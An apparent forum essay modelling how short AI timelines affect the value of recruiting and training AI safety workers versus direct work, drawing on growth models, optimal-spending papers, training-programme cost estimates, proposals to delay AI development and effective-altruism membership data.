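The model assumes recruits start useful work immediately. If they start recruiting immediately but take L years to begin useful work, T − L replaces T. The table uses continuous growth rates of 0.25 and 0.10, or about 28% and 10.5% a year.

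| Years until AI arrives | g = 0.25, no lag | g = 0.25, two-year lag | g = 0.10, no lag | g = 0.10, two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 26 | 17 | 12 |
| 20 | 590 | 360 | 64 | 50 |

Both growth rates are plausible. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the number of technical AI safety staff had grown by about 21% a year and the number of non-technical staff by about 30%. Angelina Li's *CEA is growing again* (2026) reported that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of decline. The target had been 7.5–10%.

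The growth rate makes an enormous difference with twenty years left but very little with three. Of the 4.5 person-years in the top row, the recruit does three and the people they bring in do the other 1.5. With a two-year lag, the recruit does almost all the work. A movement that expects transformative AI in three years should therefore care much more about whom it recruits than about how many people those recruits will bring in.

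The lag matters far more than the growth rate. With three years left and g = 0.25, cutting the lag from two years to six months triples the yield, from 1.1 person-years to 3.5. Raising the growth rate from 0.10 to 0.25 with the lag kept at two years increases the yield by only 8%.

A deadline also makes the movement's eventual size, the hardest number to estimate in Cotton-Barratt's model, less important. His first movement grows at a rate of about 0.365 a year, so it would go from 10,000 members to about 30,000 in three years. With a deadline three years away, one recruit is worth 5.4 years of work, whether the movement would eventually have stopped growing at 100,000 members or 10 million.

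*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a simpler argument for recruitment, that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for life gets almost double the impact. By the same arithmetic as above, with three years left and a two-year lag, the friend adds one year to the recruiter's three, a gain of about a third. With a six-month lag, the gain is over 80%. Asked about timelines, the grantmaker replied that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work in less than a year. If that is typical, most of the gain remains.

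### What a recruit costs

Recruitment is worthwhile if it leads to more direct work than the movement would have produced by putting the same resources into direct work. The resources used to recruit each person therefore have to be measured in the same unit as direct work, person-years.

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin estimated that the programme cost roughly $12,000–30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, with outer estimates of $6,000 and $60,000. Funding an existing researcher for a year cost about $80,000, so the money spent to gain a new one could have funded 0.15 to 0.4 person-years of existing researchers' work, or 0.75 at the pessimistic end. With three years left and a two-year lag, a yield of 1.1 person-years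 is still higher than the pessimistic figure.

As a rule of thumb, recruitment breaks even when the time left equals the lag plus the person-years spent on each recruit. If the lag is two years and each recruit takes half a person-year, recruitment stops being worthwhile about 2.5 years before AI arrives. If each recruit also takes three months of an experienced researcher's time, the cutoff moves only to about 2.7 years before arrival. Shortening the lag by a year would move the cutoff a year closer to arrival.

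These costs leave out the recruit's salary. The omission hardly matters if a movement has more money than good people to employ. But if money is scarce, paying the recruit means not paying someone else, and the movement gains only the difference in value between their work. Holton and Yagudin pointed out that a university, company or government may pay the salary instead, and then the movement gets the research for the cost of recruitment alone.

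Many recruits would also have joined the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the research fellowship MATS, said while raising money for its 2026 programmes that each additional fellow costs $40,800. That would pay for about half a person-year of research. With three years left and a two-year lag, the fellowship breaks even if about 45% of those fellows would not otherwise have joined the field. With a six-month lag, which may be more realistic for fellows who arrive with strong technical skills, 15% is enough.

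Nobody has measured the true share. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group and only one had published a full cost per outcome. She argued that a graduate who gets a safety job adds to the field only if the graduate would not have got the job without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

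Direct work also attracts people. Cotton-Barratt thought that a lack of credible work was holding back the growth of interest in existential risk in 2015, and that doing such work was therefore among the best ways to recruit. The break-even test undervalues direct work wherever this is still true.

### When nobody knows the date

The simplest way to allow for uncertainty about the date is to assume a constant annual rate of arrival, h. The rate applies continuously, so h = 0.5 means a 39% chance of arrival within the next twelve months, and h = 0.3 means 26%.

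The group that one recruit starts grows at rate g, while the chance that AI has not yet arrived shrinks at rate h. If h is larger, the expected amount of work in each future year gets smaller, and the total over all years is:

expected person-years from one extra recruit = 1 ÷ (h − g)

With g = 0.25, this gives 4 person-years at h = 0.5 and 20 at h = 0.3. The value of a recruit is five times as high, although the average wait for AI increases only from 2 years to 3.3. If the recruit takes two years to become ready, the total is multiplied by the chance that AI has not arrived by then, which is 37% at h = 0.5 and 55% at h = 0.3. This reduces the totals to about 1.5 and 11 person-years.

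The yearly chance of arrival (h) exceeds the movement's growth rate (g) when the median arrival date is less than one doubling time away, which is 2.8 years at g = 0.25. The AI Futures Project's November forecast, with a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, corresponds to an h of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Ord's median of 2038 corresponds to about 0.06, well below the growth rate.

When h is below g, the expected work grows every year, so the formula gives no finite answer. Real movements eventually stop growing, and reaching the plateau a little early doesn't make a movement any larger afterwards. The next table shows the expected yield at g = 0.25 with no lag, for movements that stop at 10 or 100 times their present size.

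| Yearly chance of arrival (h) | Plateau at 10 times present size | Plateau at 100 times present size | No plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 99 | No limit |

At h = 0.5 the plateau hardly matters, because AI usually arrives long before the movement reaches it. At h = 0.1 a recruit is worth five times as much in a movement that can grow a hundredfold as in one that can grow tenfold. As h approaches zero, the calculation becomes the same as Cotton-Barratt's, and with his growth rate and a tenfold plateau it gives his figure of 25 years.

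A constant h is unrealistic, because the yearly chance implied by most forecasts rises for a while and then falls. Optimal-control models can allow for this by computing the best mix of recruitment and direct work for all years at once.

### Outside events and weaker recruits

The formulas assume that members cause the movement's growth. Cotton-Barratt warned that if outside events such as a new technology or a political shock drive it, an extra member today may have a much smaller long-run effect. Suppose members cause only half the growth and news about AI causes the rest. With ten years left and g = 0.25, one recruit is worth 20 person-years instead of 45. If members cause none of it, the recruit is worth only the ten years they work themselves. With three years left, a recruit is worth 4.5 person-years if members cause all the growth and 3 if they cause none.

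The two causes are hard to separate. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth since 2017 to public interest in AI, but much of it to active recruitment and training. Paid advertising is another source of growth that doesn't compound through members. A comment on *Is EA growing?*, a review of growth figures for 2018, warned against treating the effective altruism newsletter's subscriber numbers as a sign of organic interest because promotion had driven them so heavily.

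Rapid growth may also bring in weaker recruits. One reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Others replied that much of the field's impact comes from outside research, and the reader agreed that the worry applied much less to policy and communications. If half of recruits contribute nothing, the yield with three years left and a two-year lag falls from 1.1 to about 0.6. That still covers AI Safety Camp's middle estimates but barely exceeds the cost of an extra MATS fellow.

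Careless selection does more damage to a movement that expects transformative AI to arrive late, because weaker recruits may also be worse at finding good people, and this effect compounds over time. Suppose newcomers are half as good as present members at both research and recruitment. With g = 0.25 and no lag, the three-year yield drops from 4.5 to 1.8, and the twenty-year yield drops from 590 to 45.

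### When a few late arrivals dominate the average

The estimate of 20 person-years at h = 0.3 is less reliable than it looks, because half of it comes from work done more than 14 years from now. There is only a 1.6% chance that transformative AI takes that long to arrive, and the movement would have to be over 30 times its present size by then.

Uncertainty about h makes the problem worse. Suppose someone is 90% sure that h is 0.5 and thinks there is a 10% chance it is 0.1, in a movement that can grow a hundredfold. The expected yield is 13.5 person-years, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the case where h is 0.1. Economists have found a similar effect in discounting. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero* cites Martin Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible discount rate determines the average rate over long periods, because the higher rates soon stop contributing.

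Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a person-year is worth the same in every future. If each doubling of total effort helps about equally, as Cotton-Barratt assumed in his other 2015 paper, a recruit's value depends on the percentage they add to the total.

If a movement of N people has always grown at rate g, it will have done N × e^(gT) ÷ g person-years of work by date T. An extra recruit increases this by a fraction (1 − e^(−gT)) ÷ N, which can never exceed 1 ÷ N however late AI arrives. One extra person-year of direct work today increases it by g × e^(−gT) ÷ N. Averaging each over the possible arrival dates and dividing the first by the second gives a simple result:

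value of one extra recruit = 1 ÷ h person-years of direct work today

The growth rate no longer appears in the formula for a recruit's value. A recruit is worth 2 person-years at h = 0.5 and 3.3 at h = 0.3, compared with 4 and 20 when every person-year counts equally. With a two-year lag and g = 0.25, the values fall to about 0.45 and 1.1. The value at h = 0.5 is then slightly less than an extra MATS fellow costs, even if every fellow is a real addition.

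So the strongest case for recruitment depends on late person-years being worth as much as early ones. Someone who thinks the field will have plenty of people by 2040 should use figures closer to 1 ÷ h and examine the lag carefully before paying for a training programme.

### The controversial campaign with three years left

With a deadline, the loss is much smaller for the campaign that gained 300 recruits and lost 1% of the eventual membership. The movement will have about 30,000 members in three years, so most of the 10,000 people missing at its plateau would not have joined in time anyway.

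With no lag, each of the 300 recruits is worth 5.4 person-years, for a total of about 1,600. Suppose the controversy drives away 1% of present members and keeps the movement 1% smaller until AI arrives. The movement then loses 100 people and their recruits, or about 540 person-years. The campaign now adds three times as much work as it loses.

A two-year lag removes nearly all of this advantage. The 300 newcomers contribute only about 360 person-years before AI arrives. The 100 members who leave already know how to do the work, so the movement loses three full years from each, plus a little from people they would have recruited, or about 320 person-years in total. Any damage to the movement's standing with governments could easily outweigh the remaining gain of 40 person-years, since a small group without opponents may influence policy more than a larger group with vocal ones.

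An organiser who doesn't know when AI will arrive has to weigh both outcomes. Suppose recruits need no training, and AI arrives either three years from now or twenty years after the movement reaches one million members. The campaign gains about 1,100 person-years in the first case and loses about 120,000 in the second. If every person-year counts equally, a 1% chance of the late date is enough to make the campaign not worth running. If the organiser instead goes by the percentage change in total work, the campaign adds about 1.3% in the first case and subtracts about 0.5% in the second, so it is worth running unless the probability of the late date is above roughly 70%.

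## Models of the best schedule for investing and spending

Every year, a movement chooses between recruitment, saving and direct work, and each choice limits the next. Money spent on research in 2027 can't pay for training in 2028. A researcher who spends a year mentoring publishes less but trains people who can mentor others.

Optimal control is a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole schedule of decisions at once. The modeller lists the relevant resources, such as money and members, and writes an equation for how each changes in response to spending. Another equation defines the goal, for example the chance that AI goes well. The solution is the schedule that gives the best final result.

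To find the best schedule, the method assigns each stock a value at every date, equal to how much one more unit would improve the final result. Whenever the best schedule includes both spending and saving, the last dollar spent does as much good as the last dollar saved. If the last dollar spent in 2027 did more good than the last dollar saved, the movement could improve its schedule by spending more that year.

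### A movement with people and money

Nuño Sempere began one of the most general models of this kind in 2020, with the economist Phil Trammell as mentor. It describes a movement with two stocks, labour and capital. Members can do direct work, recruit others or earn money for the movement. The movement can spend its capital on direct work or recruitment, or leave it invested. Some members die or lose interest each year, so the movement shrinks unless it recruits. The goal is to do the most total good over all future years, with later years discounted.

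Their main results apply to a "patient" movement, one that satisfies this condition:

δ < r − γη

Here δ is the yearly discount rate, which includes the chance of losing everything, and r is the return on investments. Wages grow at rate γ, and η measures how quickly extra output loses value as the total rises. One example in Sempere's early draft used a 6% return, 3% wage growth and an η of 1.1. The right-hand side is then 2.7%, well above the draft's discount rate of 0.5%, so a movement with that discount rate counts as patient.

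A movement that expects transformative AI probably has a δ above the limit. If AI's arrival would end the movement's chance to help, δ should include the yearly chance of arrival. Even Ord's median of 2038 implies a yearly chance of about 6%, more than twice the limit. With these values, the median would have to be more than 25 years away for δ to stay below the limit.

For a patient movement, the number of members approaches a constant, and so do the share who recruit and the share who do direct work. Spending on recruitment and on direct work both keep growing, but at different rates, so one eventually takes nearly all the money. Sempere and Trammell compare the case where recruitment takes nearly all of it to a Ponzi scheme. Labour is then so scarce relative to money that paying for recruitment is the best way to get more people into direct work. In the long run, members also stop earning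 money for the movement, since it has plenty.

The constant size comes from how the model treats recruitment. Suppose 5% of members leave each year, and the number of recruits rises only with the square root of membership, whatever the movement spends. A movement of 10,000 that gains 500 people a year also loses 500, so it stays the same size. At 2,500 members it would gain 250 and lose 125, and at 40,000 it would gain 1,000 and lose 2,000. The movement therefore returns to 10,000 whether it starts above or below that size.

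If money can always buy more recruits, this ceiling disappears. Sempere's draft made that assumption, and its membership grew by about 3% a year indefinitely, partly because the draft also assumed that recruiting became 1% easier each year. Sempere later agreed that the constant size depended on severely diminishing returns to recruitment, which nobody had established.

One reader objected to the other half of the mechanism, the steady loss of members. The formula for the movement's final size breaks down if members don't leave, and the reader doubted that the assumed losses had any empirical basis. The reader also pointed out that many people may have found effective altruism online or through its direct work, without anyone recruiting them. Other movements seem to have grown geometrically for a while without expensive recruitment. Another reader noted that donors drift away too. That would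 lower the effective return on saving, so even fewer movements would count as patient.

These results also describe the very long run, and Sempere's draft included simulations lasting 10,000 years. In the early years of its main simulation, nearly everyone in the movement earned money, and the movement shrank slightly before growing. A movement with a deadline needs a model in which the deadline determines the best schedule for investing and spending.

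### Spending money before an uncertain date

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built two such models. Both maximise the probability that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, goes well. In the first, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides it between research and influence over AI developers. Ignoring some optional features, the equations for money and research are:

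change in money = investment growth − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the research budget buys only 23% more research in that year. Influence follows a similar equation but fades faster, at 25% a year, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

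Under the best schedules, funders mostly spent between 5% and 35% of their money each year until 2030, whereas the community was actually spending at most about 3%. The highest rate was for a hard safety problem and a median AI arrival date of 2030. With a hard problem and a median of 2050, the best rate fell to around 5–6.5%. The S-shaped curve probably explains much of this difference, because a funder at the flat beginning of the curve can save enough to reach the steep part only if there is time.

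Uncertainty about the other inputs lowers the recommended spending rate. When Cook let nearly all of them vary, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, though this result came from few simulations. One commenter suspected that spending much faster would do harm by giving effective altruism a reputation for waste. The model can't represent this harm because its equations are set up so that extra spending always helps at least a little.

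Trammell thought the approach was promising but that its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One mistake, he said, was that the value of last-minute spending after a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is coming on a known date, depended on the units used for money. Cook replied that the main results included no spending after an alarm. However, the error undermines a separate finding that a six-month alarm would raise the objective by 36%.

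### Using up capacity

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the problem an organiser faces. It has a stock, K, of things that grow, including people, skills, trust, money and some kinds of knowledge. The movement can "crunch", using up this capacity to produce work that helps immediately. It might call in favours from policymakers or put safety ideas into practice on current AI systems. The results form a second stock, C, which fades over time.

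If the movement crunches at rate x, the stocks change as follows:

change in K = growth rate × K − x

change in C = x^0.3 × competition factor − 0.5 × C

The competition factor falls over time, to no less than 0.5, as more groups try to influence the same people. The chance of success if AGI arrives is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−κ(C − σ)))

This is another S-shaped curve. The chance is 50% when C equals σ, and κ sets the curve's steepness. The model averages this chance over all possible arrival dates and discounts by 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work useless.

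Capacity grows by 40% a year at first, and the rate falls towards 20%. This growth makes waiting attractive, but saving everything for one final effort is inefficient. Output scales with effort to the power of 0.3, so ten times the effort only doubles the output.

Cook and Corlouer use a decay rate of 0.5 and give the share of work that is still useful as 37%, apparently after one year. At that rate, however, 61% is still useful after one year, half after about 17 months, and 37% after two years. If they meant 37% after one year, the rate should have been 1, and only 14% would still be useful after two years.

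With a median arrival date of 2030, the best schedule crunched 5–10% of capacity a year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it crunched at most about 3% a year in the early years. Even in the 2030 case, capacity would have kept growing by at least 10% a year.

These percentages are much lower than the money model's, largely because the models make different assumptions about the returns to saving and how long work keeps its value. Capacity grows faster than money, whose growth rate starts at 20% a year and slows to 8.5%. Research also loses only about 3% of its value each year, so work done several years early keeps nearly all its value until AGI arrives. A movement therefore has less reason to postpone lasting research than to postpone seeking a favour from a politician who may soon leave office.

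An organiser could also follow the model's advice and have more than 5–10% of members doing direct work, as long as the work didn't exhaust them or use up trust that the movement would need later. Crunching uses up capacity, whereas a researcher who works at a sustainable pace can carry on next year and may have become better at the job. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) notes that many activities that look like crunching also build skills.

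### Why the heaviest crunching comes late

In all of Cook and Corlouer's cases, maximum crunching begins after the most likely arrival date. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it meant the model must be wrong.

Delaying effort is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI arriving falls, after allowing for the discount. Suppose AGI is 10% less likely to arrive next year than this year, but capacity will grow by 20%. Saving a unit of capacity until next year gives 1.2 units with 0.9 times the chance of being needed, or 1.08 times the expected benefit. At AGI's most likely arrival date, the probability has only just stopped rising, so the best time for maximum effort is later.

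The forecasts also peak very early. In the 2030 case, Cook and Corlouer gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and 75% by 2040, then fitted a log-normal curve, which has a long right tail. That curve peaks around 2024, about two years after they wrote. By the same calculation, the 2040 and 2050 cases peak around 2027 and 2033. Most of the probability in the 2030 case still falls after 2024, so a movement that saved most of its effort until then would probably still have been able to prepare before AGI arrived.

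So the assumed growth is a better reason to reject the model than the late peak. In the 2030 case, the probability of arrival never falls by more than about 14% a year, while capacity grows by 20% a year even after its growth has slowed. The incentive to postpone therefore lasts until extra work adds little to the chance of success. If growth were only 5% a year, the heaviest crunching would come much closer to the most likely arrival date.

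### The capacity model with less time left

The 2030 case was seven or eight years away in 2022, so it says little about arrival within a year or two. A simpler version, which is not Cook and Corlouer's, gives a rough idea of what changes. Suppose the yearly chance of arrival h and the growth rate g are constant, and each unit of crunched work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the exponent is still 0.3, the best plan uses up a constant share of capacity:

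share crunched each year = (h − 0.3g) ÷ 0.7

The decay rate doesn't appear in the formula because it reduces the value of all crunching by the same proportion. The table applies the formula with continuous rates and no other discounting.

| Yearly chance of arrival (h) | g = 0.10 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 61% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 32% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 4% | Postpone |
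| 0.06 | 4% | Postpone | Postpone |

"Postpone" means that saving always beats crunching. For a real movement, that could be true only until it neared its plateau. As a check, a 2030 median seen from 2022 corresponds to an h of about 0.09. Adding Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount and using their eventual growth rate of 20% gives about 7% a year, which is within their range of 5–10%.

When transformative AI is likely to arrive soon, the growth rate makes little difference, and the movement should use up capacity faster than it can replace it. If h is between 0.4 and 0.9, as the AI Futures Project's November forecast implies, and g = 0.25, capacity would halve in about nine months to three years. With Ord's median, the same movement would keep building capacity.

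The simplification probably exaggerates the contrast. A movement that has barely begun may be on the flat early part of the S-shaped curve, where a rushed effort achieves almost nothing. Some capacity is also hard to use up quickly. For example, a movement can't have half of its students giving policy advice by the end of the year.

### The cost of preparing for the wrong date

Cook's follow-up measured what happens to a movement that follows the best schedule for the wrong forecast. One forecast had a median of 2027, with a 50% chance of arrival between 2025 and 2030. The other had a median of 2039, with a 50% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2060. In the capacity model, with a safety problem of medium difficulty, the discounted chances of success were:

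| Correct forecast | Schedule for 2027 median | Schedule for 2039 median |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 median | 13.4% | 11.3% |
| 2039 median | 14.8% | 21.7% |

A movement loses about 7 percentage points if it wrongly prepares for the early date, and about 2 if it wrongly prepares for the later one. If it rushes too early, it gives up capacity that would have compounded for years. If it builds for too long and AGI arrives early, it loses less because even the right plan would have helped less.

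The summary of Cook's post contradicts the post's worked results on which correction gains more in the money model. In the summary, someone who is nearly certain of the later forecast gains 40% by switching to the correct early one, and the opposite correction gains 20%. In the worked results, the gains are 20% and 35% respectively. The worked results are more likely to be right, because Cook also writes in the analysis that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain the most.

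This challenges Delaney's argument that preparing for early arrival is the safer mistake because there is time to replan afterwards. But the movement in Cook's model keeps following a schedule based on the 2027 forecast even if AGI still hasn't arrived by 2035. A movement that noticed its mistake in 2029 would lose less than the table shows, although it couldn't recover the people and trust it had already used up.

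Small changes in belief matter much less. Changing the probability given to one forecast by less than 10 percentage points, or from 40% to 60%, hardly improved the result. An organiser who can't redesign a training programme after every timelines update therefore probably loses little. But Cook was less confident in these results than in the original paper, and expected the gains to be smaller in a model that allowed for more uncertainty.

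### When leftover money still matters

The researcher Michael Dickens built a simpler model in which the best spending schedule is much slower. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the funder has paid for enough research. Otherwise, the remaining money does some good afterwards.

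With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate was 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. With a median a century away, the funder spent nothing for 50 years.

All three models support spending faster when timelines are shorter, but Dickens's highest rate is only a seventh of Cook and Corlouer's. This is partly because Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder gets no benefit from money left over when AGI arrives. An earlier version of Dickens's model made the same assumption and recommended far higher rates, sometimes spending everything at once. Someone who expects money to be worthless after transformative AI, or who cares only about surviving its arrival, should therefore give less weight to the 5% figure. Modeling decisions once a decade is also too coarse for a movement that may have three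 years left.

In response to a reader's question, Dickens applied the model to labour, assuming that the movement had 1% of the labour it needed, that capacity building returned 20% a year and that the median date was 2050. Under the model's best schedule, all labour went into capacity building until 2050. At 20% a year, growing a hundredfold takes about 25 years, so the movement would reach the required size shortly before the median date. Dickens also tried a version in which people kept working after finishing a piece of research. All labour still went into capacity building for three decades, though Dickens wasn't sure this version handled labour correctly.

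With only three years left, the same movement would grow from 1% to 1.7% of what it needed. Neither growth nor immediate research would be likely to solve the problem in time, so the best schedule in the model would probably be the one suited to a late arrival, even if an early one was more likely. Cook and Corlouer found that planning for a late arrival for this reason was only occasionally right. The present chance of success had to be very low, large gains had to be within reach over the next few decades, and the discount rate had to be low. Influence also had to stay cheap or matter little.

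### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's inputs are now mainly of historical interest. They estimated the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. A commenter on Sempere and Trammell's model had warned that FTX could easily lose 90% of its value, but Cook and Corlouer's main model treated growth as smooth. The movement's money could shrink only in the later simulations, which varied the inputs.

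The forecasts have changed too. In October 2022, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. Lifland and colleagues now expect fully automated AI research in 2027, so some current forecasts are earlier than the paper's earliest case. The published percentages are best matched to current forecasts by the time remaining. The 5–10% figure suits a median seven or eight years away, which in December 2026 means about 2034.

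AI could also do much of the safety research. Cook and Corlouer's model treats safety research and AI capabilities as independent, though its users can assume that research gets cheaper over time. If AI systems become good safety researchers shortly before transformative AI arrives, money to run them could be worth more than many half-trained recruits. That would be a reason to save money even when there is little time left to build a larger movement.

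Work done outside the movement is harder to model. Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, was its poor treatment of outside research. If universities, governments and companies solve the problem, the movement's schedule hardly matters. If they solve only part of it, the best schedule depends on which part and when.

Trammell pointed out that a funder who controls only some of the movement's money has to consider how other funders will respond, which turns the optimisation into a problem in game theory. Suppose the community should spend 12% of its money this year but plans to spend 3%. A small funder might then do the most good by spending everything now, even though that would be a bad plan for the whole community. Cook and Corlouer thought that treating funders as a single decision-maker was a reasonable approximation because most funders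 of AI safety shared the same goal.

### A movement that changes the arrival date

All these models take the forecast of when AI will arrive as given, even though part of the AI safety movement wants to slow AI development, and success would give everyone else more time. Cook and Corlouer suggested that a later version could let the arrival date depend on the movement's influence. They doubted that this would change the results much, because they thought the movement had little power to delay AGI, particularly if it was coming soon.

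A recent decision by Anthropic gives some idea of how much a company's delay can achieve. Lotz (2026) reported the decision on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

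In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the forecasters thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

For a field of 1,000 people, two or three extra days amount to about 5–8 person-years of work. The delay may be worth more than that, because better security could reduce the danger even if AI arrives on the same day. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But it would be wrong to credit the movement with all of these benefits, because nobody has shown what Anthropic would have done without outside pressure.

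Restricting how companies use new models could have a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop its successors. Lifland estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout.

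Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's.

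A limit on computing power looks much stronger. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 on the share of computing power used to improve AI capabilities would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They thought a year was most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted people to use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

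Efforts to win such measures would clearly be crunching, since they use up trust and political goodwill for an immediate result. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argued that most non-technical people in AI safety should work towards a pause or a major slowdown within 6 to 12 months. The models here can't determine whether that is right, because it depends on how likely the campaign is to succeed and how much a failed attempt would damage the movement's influence.

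A successful campaign would also make slower investments more valuable. In the earlier example, a recruit with a two-year lag joins a movement with g = 0.25 three years before transformative AI. An extra year before transformative AI would raise the recruit's expected contribution from 1.1 person-years to 2.6, while two or three extra days would raise it by less than 1%.

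## How fast the communities have grown

Neither community has grown at the single steady rate that a growth model requires. Effective altruism roughly doubled each year in the mid-2010s, grew very slowly by some measures just before 2020, expanded quickly in 2021 and 2022, shrank after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and grew by 20–25% in 2025. The AI safety field seems to have grown more steadily, but estimates of its size and growth rate depend heavily on how people count it.

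### The slowdown before 2020

Effective altruism has no membership list, so people measure it by what its supporters do, such as joining a Facebook group, pledging money or attending a conference. A commenter on *Is EA growing?* pieced together one of the longest series, which covers the main Facebook group, from archived web pages and other sources. The table uses the group's actual statistics for the last two years.

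| 1 January | Members | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,905 | |
| 2015 | 4,535 | 138% |
| 2016 | 8,610 | 90% |
| 2017 | 11,983 | 39% |
| 2018 | 14,398 | 20% |
| 2019 | 15,294 | 6% |

Joining a Facebook group takes one click, and people who lose interest rarely leave, so membership totals overstate the active community and would barely fall if it shrank. According to *What caused EA movement growth to slow down?*, if the community had doubled every year, it would have had about 200,000 members by the end of 2019, but it had at most 20,000.

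The number of active members was probably well below that. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey* estimated that there were about 6,500 active members in 2019, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000, and that about 2,300 of them were highly engaged. The researchers had to guess how many members did not answer the survey. By comparing the survey with other data, they estimated that about 40% of highly engaged members answered it, and a smaller share of the rest.

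At the pace Cotton-Barratt assumed in 2015, the community would have had about 17,600 members by 2019. He may have counted people differently, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to project one strong year's growth far into the future.

The slowdown became a subject of public argument in March 2021, when the blogger Applied Divinity Studies (2021) published *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* The post pointed out that Google searches for effective altruism were no more common than in 2015. Growth in Giving What We Can's membership had also peaked in 2015, although funders had since paid for a lot of community building. The blogger suspected that interest in effective altruism is mostly innate and that nearly everyone who had it had already found the movement. If so, the movement was close to its maximum size, and more recruitment would achieve little.

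Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the slowdown was partly deliberate. Two popular books had brought in many newcomers in 2015, and organisations then focused on helping those people do something useful. He guessed that the money committed to the movement and the number of people willing to change careers were still growing by perhaps 20% a year, though he had no good source for this. He also accepted that a movement that stops reaching new people eventually runs out of people to involve more deeply.

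The blogger's follow-up, *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, concluded that effective altruism was stagnating in some ways but not others. It had become less of a mass movement as it shifted its focus from donations to careers.

Giving What We Can's experience is evidence that the movement had not run out of potential members. The organisation had gone several years without a full-time leader. Within months of getting one, it was adding members faster than ever, though its percentage growth was still lower than in the early years.

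### The expansion and the FTX collapse

Growth had already picked up in several places by the time of this argument. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) compiled public data on the expansion and what came after it. From June 2020 to early November 2022, the movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month. In October 2022, the Effective Altruism Forum had 143% more active logged-in users than a year earlier. Attendance at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, rose from about 2,600 in 2021 to 4,100 in 2022, counting people once for each event they attended. The number of known active local groups rose from 276 to 362.

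Some of this growth came from publicity around a widely reported book, which the movement can't count on every year. MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022, and monthly visits to the movement's homepage rose from 10,000–20,000 to about 50,000 in October.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, and people in the movement had expected the FTX Foundation to become one of its biggest funders. Most of the public measures then changed direction.

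| Measure | Before the collapse | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month | Down 153 a month |
| Active forum users | Up 143% in a year | Almost no change in a year |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Higher than a year earlier in every month since 2017 | About 20% lower than a year earlier by September |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | Growing | Down about 70% |

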